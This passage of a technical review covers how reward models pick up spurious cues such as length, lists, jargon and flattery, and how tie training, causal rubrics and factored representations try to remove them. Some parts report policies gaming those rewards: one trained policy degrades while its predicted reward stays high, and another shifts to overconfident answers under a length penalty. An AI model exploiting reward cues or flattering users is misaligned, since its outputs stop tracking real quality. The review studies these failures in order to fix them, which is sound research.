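which is smallest when $m=0$. A tie therefore acts as a penalty on the squared margin. Only distractors contribute to that margin, so the penalty leaves causal weights alone, unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights.

To find where training ends, let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons. In the approximation for small differences used earlier, ordinary training ends where $\Sigma\theta=2\mu$. Ties have an average difference of zero, because the coin cancels it, and contribute only a matrix $T$ of squared distractor differences. Dividing the new equations by $\alpha$ gives

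$$\Sigma_{cc}\theta_c+\Sigma_{cz}\theta_z=2\mu_c,\qquad \Sigma_{zc}\theta_c+\Big(\Sigma_{zz}+\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}T\Big)\theta_z=2\mu_z$$

The only change is the extra term next to $\theta_z$. Eliminating $\theta_c$ relates the new distractor weights to the old ones:

$$\theta_z^{\text{new}}=\Big(R+\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}T\Big)^{-1}R\,\theta_z^{\text{old}},\qquad R=\Sigma_{zz}-\Sigma_{zc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cz}$$

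Suppose every distractor has variance $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary comparisons and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, with no correlation among the distractors in either. Since $R$ can't exceed $\lambda_0$ in any direction,

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_z^{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_z^{\text{old}}\rVert}\le\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

With 75% ordinary pairs and a variance ratio $\sigma^2/\lambda_0$ of 5, the bound is $0.75/(0.75+0.25\times5)=0.375$, so the distractor weights shrink by at least 62.5%. Moya and colleagues prove the same bound with an additional stability assumption, which isn't needed with this order of elimination. Their bound doesn't depend on how the distractor got its weight, so the problem with Theorem 4.1 doesn't affect it.

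When the same mixture of data is used in the earlier two-input example, with a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the ties have equal amounts of food, but their sensor readings still differ because of noise.

| Training data | Weight on food reading | Weight on elbow bend | Accuracy | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 0.26 | 0.59 | 83% | 36% |
| 25% ties | 0.36 | 0.19 | 80% | 66% |

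The weights in the first and second rows are on the same scale. Ties lower accuracy on the original distribution by three points, because elbow bend did help to estimate the food. Ordinary held-out accuracy is therefore higher for the worse model, as it is when an input is deleted.

Tied pairs don't have to be exactly equal in their causal features. If the causal difference in these near-ties has a variance of 0.1, the same mixture adds only 0.03 to the causal side of the equations, compared with 1.67 on the distractor side. The random labels then shrink the causal weights slightly. In a linear simulation with this variance, Moya and colleagues found that near-ties still reduced the distractor weights about as much as the formula predicted.

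### The network test

To test ties outside the linear setting, Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data. Each option had a hidden quality that determined the simulated judge's choices. A fixed random network mixed the causal features with the distractors, so the trained network had no separate input for either.

With ordinary comparisons, accuracy after the correlation was reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy after the reversal reached about 70%, while accuracy on the original distribution held steady. Ties made little difference on the smallest training sets.

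The settings help to explain why more data did not help. Each of the ten causal features apparently measured quality with noise as large as the variation in quality, while one distractor followed quality almost exactly. The distractor therefore measured quality more accurately, and the two-input example predicts that a model will rely on it however much data it gets. The simulated judge also sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model. If the test labels came from that judge too, even a perfect reward would agree with only about 73% of them, and one that ranked everything backwards with about 27%. That would mean the network relied almost entirely on the distractor, and ties corrected almost all of the error.

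Although the paper describes this as training with direct preference optimization (DPO), the network gives each option a score and learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, which makes it a reward model. DPO proper trains the language model directly, and its reward is implicit in how much more likely training has made a response $y$ than it was under the starting model:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

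where $\beta$ is DPO's scaling constant. A distractor weight then appears directly in the model's own choices. With a separate reward model, a policy can later search for options on which that weight has a much larger effect, and a test on fixed pairs doesn't measure this danger.

### The hotel test

To test DPO itself, Moya and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Each prompt described a traveller and two hotels and asked which hotel was the better choice. The true value depended on price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities. The distractors included the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In 5,000 training comparisons, the distractors were correlated with the true value at a correlation strength of 0.99.

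The tie-trained models learned from the original comparisons plus added ties, which made up 30% of the data. For "informative" ties, the researchers paired two hotels of nearly equal value and randomly gave one the most favourable distractors and the other the least favourable. In "non-informative" ties, the distractors still followed the small difference in true value. The two rows just before the informative ties mix both kinds.

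| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.75% | 84.10% | 81.70% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.40% | 83.40% | 83.20% |
| With informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

With ordinary training, accuracy fell 28 points when the correlation was reversed but stayed above 50%, so the relevant facts outweighed the distractors in most pairs. Here the model's input included the exact price and star rating, so its reliance on distractors may come from learning the value formula imperfectly in one pass through the data rather than from missing information.

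The models with ties trained on about 2,100 extra pairs, which could explain some of the gain. Non-informative ties control for this because they add the same number of pairs. They account for 12.7 of the 22.5 points gained under reversal, and the larger contrast in distractors accounts for the other 9.8. But when the correlation was removed, the kind of tie made almost no difference.

With informative ties, accuracy was higher under reversal than under removal, even though reversal might seem the harder test. The example at the beginning of this section shows why. When the distractor's weight is smaller than the cause's, reversing a near-perfect correlation shrinks the difference in score between two hotels but seldom changes its sign. Removing the correlation adds random differences, which can change the sign when two hotels are close in value.

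The table's 74.00% accuracy for ordinary training with the correlation removed is doubtful. The paper also gives separate accuracies of 74.48% and 77.81% for the two options, and the overall accuracy should lie between them, at about 76%. Correcting the figure would not change the conclusion.

Most of the benefit came from the first ties. In another series of runs, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%. Variation between the five seeds also shrank.

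How much a planted correlation matters may depend on the training method. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. They set the degree of spurious correlation to 10% or 90%, and performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level. The best method varied with the task. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning held up better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

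### Choosing which ties to use

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) looked for the most useful ties, since ties add computation to training and some help more than others. They began with a model trained on ordinary comparisons. To make a candidate tie, they took a preferred response and applied a known transformation that changed its distractors but roughly preserved its quality.

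They measure reliance on distractors as the average squared contribution that distractors make to the margin, $E=\mathbb{E}[(\theta_z^\top\Delta z)^2]$, where $\Delta z$ is the difference in distractors. If tie $j$ has margin $m_j$, adding it with a small weight lowers $E$ in proportion to

$$A_j=\frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,a_j$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary comparisons. The tanh factor is the strength of the push from the tie, and it is zero if the model already gives both responses the same reward. The factor $a_j$ measures whether the push acts against the model's current reliance once the causal weights have readjusted. With several distractors the two factors can have opposite signs, in which case the tie increases the reliance. With a single distractor this can't happen.

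To a first approximation, the effects of different ties add up, so the best $k$ ties are those with the largest $A_j$. But computing $a_j$ requires knowing the distractors and the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. A rule that takes less compute ranks ties by margin size alone. If the distractor differences in the candidates are Gaussian and vary in the same pattern as in ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

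In linear models, neural networks and language models, both rules reduced reliance on distractors about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. The ranking is exact only for small additions. Two ties with the same contrast partly duplicate each other, because training on one shrinks the margin of the other.

Ranking by margin can also favour pairs that aren't real ties. If a transformation accidentally makes a response worse, the pair will have a large margin too, and labelling it at random would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

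### Do ties only change the data?

Tie training succeeds by weakening the planted correlation. In the mixture with 25% ties, the correlation between differences in food and elbow bend falls from 0.8 to 0.49. This can seem like cheating, but the researchers reply that ties are an unusually easy way to change the data. Nobody has to find pairs in which the better option scores lower on a particular distractor, or even know what the distractors are, because ties reduce the weight on any distractor that differs between the two tied options.

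The theory supports this reply, but the experiments don't test it fully, because in both the network and hotel tests the researchers knew the distractors and set their values in the ties. Moya and colleagues suggest that pairing responses to different prompts could vary many unknown distractors at once, but they leave open how to construct ties automatically.

Suitable ties may also not exist. In the five-item example, the distractor always equals one of the causal features, so no two items differ in the distractor alone. A random choice between two items that differ in both features would shrink both weights equally, including the causal feature's weight, which should be positive. Useful ties would have to come from new items.

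A more serious difficulty is that someone must know that the two options have equal true value. Causal confusion worries people partly because judges mistake what looks good for what is good, and such judges will also misjudge ties. The researchers accept that tie training doesn't correct wrong labels. It is meant for cases where the labels are right but the learner still gives weight to appearances. They add that a designer can judge a few ties more carefully than a whole dataset. Ties chosen by a careful judge will reduce the weight on features that impress a hasty one, but they can't make the reward better than the careful judge's own judgment.

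If the careful judge is also biased, the ties move the learned reward towards that judge's bias. Suppose the judge treats one unit of elbow bend as worth 0.2 units of food. The judge then calls a pair equal when $\Delta c=-0.2\,\Delta z$. Training pushes the margin of these pairs, $\theta_c\Delta c+\theta_z\Delta z$, towards zero, which requires $\theta_z=0.2\,\theta_c$. This reduces the bias if ordinary training gave elbow bend a larger relative weight, as in the two-input example, where $\theta_z/\theta_c$ was 2.2. If ordinary training gave elbow bend no weight, the ties would introduce the bias.

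## Reward models trained on natural text preferences

The researchers in the last section knew which feature was the distractor because they had planted it. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers contain correlations that no one planted, and there is no complete list of what makes an answer good. Some attributes are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Accuracy and tact are much harder to measure, so researchers can't calculate the true reward of an answer as Tien and colleagues could for a robot's attempt. But they can rewrite an answer to change one attribute and check whether the reward changes too.

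### Rewriting one attribute at a time

A language model that lengthens an answer will change other things too, if only by putting it in its own words. A procedure called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with part of this problem by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the attribute, giving $y^+$, and the second takes it out again, giving $y^-$. Both versions contain the rewriter's wording, so its effect should largely cancel in the average difference over $N$ questions:

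$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(q_i,y_i^+)-r(q_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They used 100 questions per attribute and collected three human votes on each pair. They then scored the pairs with four reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

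The reward models favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five attributes. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. It was only about 15% for lists, because people chose the list about as often as the reward models did.

These figures depend on how well the rewriting worked, and the paper's examples show its limits. One short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The "longer" version also recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so a higher reward for it could reflect the extra information rather than its length. The "vague" version of another answer replaces a specific claim with several general ones. This makes the answer worse, so a reward model that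 prefers it is rewarding a fault rather than an irrelevant feature.

The human votes are also an imperfect standard. People could declare a tie, which the disagreement formula counts as a vote against the rewritten answer, but a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. Any preference that people share with the reward model, such as one for flattery, will not show up as an error.

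### Where the cues come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. A slight imbalance in the training data may therefore have become a strong preference, although these correlations alone can't establish that.

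The way a dataset gets its answers can make the imbalance much larger. One cheap recipe takes two language models from the same family and always labels the larger one's answer as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this creates cues. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who always picks the answer with bold text, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, will match the label with probability

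$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_c-p_r)$$

If 70% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones contain bold text, bold text alone predicts 75% of the labels, regardless of the dataset's size. Averaging over all subjects can also hide a cue. If the shares are 80% and 20% in mathematics but 20% and 80% in programming, and the two subjects are equally common, there is no overall gap. A reward model that can distinguish the subjects can still use bold text to predict 80% of the labels.

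When a judge ranks answers from many models by quality, bold text will appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so the average difference in bold text between them shrinks. The difference disappears only if bold text is unrelated to quality across the pool. Similarly, if better models also write longer answers, length will remain a cue.

| Source of the answers | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
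|---|---|---|
| Varied pool, ranked by a language model | 55.25% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 |
| Gemma2-27B preferred to Gemma2-9B | 86.96% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B preferred to OLMo2-1B | 47.72% | 0 |

In the OLMo2 pair, length gives almost no clue to which model generated an answer, but other features still can. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems. It scored a randomly chosen preferred answer above a randomly chosen rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another.

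They then trained small language models on the comparisons with DPO. When the data came from a single pair of generators, DPO's implicit reward ranked about 27% more of the training comparisons correctly than with varied data, but the trained models did worse on benchmarks. OLMo2-1B improved by 4.80 points on average with the varied data and lost 0.14 points with the single-pair data.

This comparison changes both the number of generators and the judge. To isolate diversity, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge and labelled the answer from the stronger model as preferred. The average benchmark gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one trained model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but a fourth did not improve. All the gains were well below those from the judge-ranked data. Diversity therefore seems to help, but the effect is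 modest and could come partly from the new way of ranking the generators.

Strong cues also arise when the preferred answers follow a template and the rejected ones come from the model in training. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) found that about two thirds of the rejected answers in such a dataset were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones mainly in style. The method reverses the labels of these stylistic pairs and gives each a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With two factual pairs and three stylistic ones, the weight is 2/3, and the total push towards the template's style is $2-3\times\tfrac23=0$. This version improved accuracy, while ordinary DPO on the same answers did not.

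The balance is exact only at the first training step. Once the model prefers the correct answer in the factual pairs by a margin of 1, those two pairs push with a total force of 0.54, compared with 1 for the reversed pairs. Further training would favour the model's own style, which is one reason to stop early, as Yamamoto and Kawahara do.

### Causal rubrics and neutral pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also changed their reward models' training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. After further training on these pairs, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

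The rise is unsurprising because the rejected response in every added pair has the attribute. This trains the reward model to penalize lists, even though its earlier preference for them was close to people's. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so the benchmark would not have revealed the overcorrection. The researchers didn't train a policy on the new rewards.

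A designer also has to know which irrelevant attributes to target. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this requirement by changing the causes of quality instead. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Each rewrite forms a causal pair with the original, with the better version as the winner.

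Everything the rewrite leaves unchanged should cancel out when the two answers are compared. If only factuality changes, the comparison gives no reason to reward length. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized linear model, the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a cause never changes a spurious attribute, but they acknowledge in their discussion that it can, because a clearer answer may also be longer. If clarity and length always rise together, causal pairs can't show which of them matters.

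Crome uses neutral pairs to try to address this. It attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so the longer one should get no advantage. As with tie training, the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

These pairs leave a loophole, however. Let $m$ be 1 if an answer addresses the question and 0 if it doesn't, let $c$ be its quality and $z$ its length, and consider the reward

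$$r=m\,(c+wz)$$

Both answers to an unrelated question get a reward of zero, so every neutral pair is a tie for any $w$. The reward model can therefore fit these pairs and still reward length whenever the answer is relevant. Whether it does depends on what is easier for the network to learn, so the experiments are better evidence than the argument.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and compared several kinds of neutral pairs. One alternative keeps the original question and rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content but keep its own style. Another paraphrases an answer. Every version with neutral pairs did better than causal pairs alone. Unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, 5.4% above an earlier augmentation method called RRM. Matching the content gave the best result on reWordBench, which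 repeats the comparisons after changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases or odd punctuation. This is consistent with the loophole, since matched answers do address the question, and the model must therefore learn to score them equally even when their lengths differ.

Crome's main version also scored higher than RRM on reWordBench, but largely because it already scored higher on RewardBench. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% between the two benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

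To test the effect of optimization, they used best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then compared the answers selected using Crome with those selected using an ordinary reward model. With 4 samples, Crome won 28.1% of the comparisons and lost 13.9%. With 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Excluding ties, it won 67% in both cases. That share should have risen with $N$ if rare cues had increasingly misled the ordinary reward model.

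### Splitting the representation

A reward model could instead learn an internal representation in which causal and spurious factors are separate. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from the vector $h$ that a language model computes for a question and answer. Their method, CausalRM, turns $h$ into two smaller vectors, $z^c$ and $z^n$, and calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone. The encoder that produces them minimizes

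$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c)+\lambda_1 K(z^c)+\lambda_2\lVert h-\hat h(z^c,z^n)\rVert^2+\lambda_3 K(z^n)-\lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}(z^n)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The $K$ terms limit how much information each vector can hold, and the squared term requires the two vectors together to reconstruct $h$. In the last term, a separate network learns to predict people's choices from $z^n$, while the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.

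This objective separates features that predict the labels from those that don't, which doesn't necessarily separate causes from correlates. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, length predicts their choices, so the last term pushes length out of $z^n$. The reconstruction term then favors encoding it in $z^c$, where the reward can use it. Limiting the information in $z^c$ helps only if another feature makes length redundant, which requires an accurate measure of quality.

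The method still did well in practice. The table shows results on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, where the final answer can be checked objectively. Before reinforcement learning, the policy answered 66.9% of the problems correctly.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
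| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard reward model on held-out pairs, but the policy trained with it got far worse while the predicted reward stayed high. The robot experiments showed the same pattern with a planted cue, but the text data had no planted cue. Like CausalRM, InfoRM limits the information in its representation, so compression alone can't explain CausalRM's success.

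Yang and colleagues also plotted the average reward of preferred solutions against their length. CausalRM's average was nearly flat, whereas the other reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions. But the plot combines solutions to different problems, and adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one problem doesn't change how those answers compare with each other. A flat line therefore doesn't show that the reward ignores length when comparing two answers to the same problem.

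### When the causal factors can be recovered

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a learner can recover the non-spurious factors under certain conditions. In their first theorem, the designer has a variable $S$ that stands for the spurious attribute, such as answer length, and they define the non-spurious factors as those independent of $S$. If every other factor varies enough with $S$, a learner that matches the distribution of texts and $S$ recovers the independent factors, up to a reversible transformation.

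Ordinary preference data violates the independence condition when the spurious attribute $S$ correlates with the true reward, which is the case that matters here. If all the causes of the reward were jointly independent of $S$, the reward would be independent of $S$ too. So if better answers are longer, at least one cause of quality depends on length, and the method will class that cause as spurious and discard it. The theorem suits problems in which length is unrelated to quality but judges favour longer answers anyway.

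Their second result doesn't require $S$ but does require several judges. Each judge's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors. Every judge must use all the true factors, no spurious factor can be common to all the judges, and the judges' weights must vary enough to tell the factors apart. If one judge uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the method keeps factors 3 and 4, which they share.

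These conditions are hard for ordinary data to meet. If a single language model labels a dataset, every factor it uses counts as a true factor. More judges help only if their biases differ because, as Ng and colleagues note, a spurious factor that everyone uses looks exactly like a true one. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges all chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Some true factors will also be missing, because not every annotator checks the facts.

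Their text experiments cover only the case with a known $S$ and use correlations they planted. In one test, colour was associated with positive shoe reviews and size with negative ones, and they varied this association from complete agreement to complete reversal. The worst accuracy was 31% for an ordinary reward model and 60% for theirs. A reward model that used all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, reached 55%, so most of the gain in worst-case accuracy came from the new representation as a whole rather than from removing the spurious factors. Removing them did, however, greatly reduce a separate measure of bias.

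### When length is part of quality

Some questions need long answers, and complete answers are often longer than incomplete ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and warns that existing remedies often overcorrect. It aims only to stop length from changing the reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same.

A made-up example shows the cost of going further. Let an answer contain $I$ informative sentences and $P$ sentences of padding, so that its length is $L=I+P$. Suppose that $I$ and $P$ vary independently by the same amount, and that a perfect reward equals $I$. Its best linear prediction from length is $L/2$, up to a constant. If a designer subtracts this to remove the correlation, the new reward is

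$$I-\tfrac12(I+P)=\tfrac12(I-P)$$

This reward is uncorrelated with length, but when the quantities are Gaussian it ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, down from 100%. It gives a score of 1 to an answer with ten informative sentences and eight of padding, but 2.5 to one with five informative sentences and no padding. A stronger length penalty could even reward a policy for deleting information.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They did four runs per setting.

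| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, in which the policy exploits another feature that the reward model scores highly, here confidence, once longer answers no longer earn more reward. The shorter answers may also have lost information or reasoning that the policy needed to get the facts right, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

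Brevity and sycophancy are also linked in ordinary answers. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the trained model showed no significant increase in it.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against answer length and subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But among answers to the same question, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On school mathematics problems,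 all five favoured longer answers, and best-of-$N$ accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

An overall correlation near zero can hide such preferences. Suppose that two answers to a simple question have 50 and 150 words and rewards of 1 and 0, while two answers to a harder question have 250 and 350 words and rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and reward across all four answers is zero, but the shorter answer to each question scores one point higher. A policy trained on these rewards will learn to give shorter answers, because it chooses between answers to the same question.

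Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every answer is known. They construct four starting policies that the same correction affects differently, although every such score is the same for all four. Telling the effects apart requires measuring true reward and other attributes, such as confidence and flattery, on the answers the policies produce. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of these measurements.
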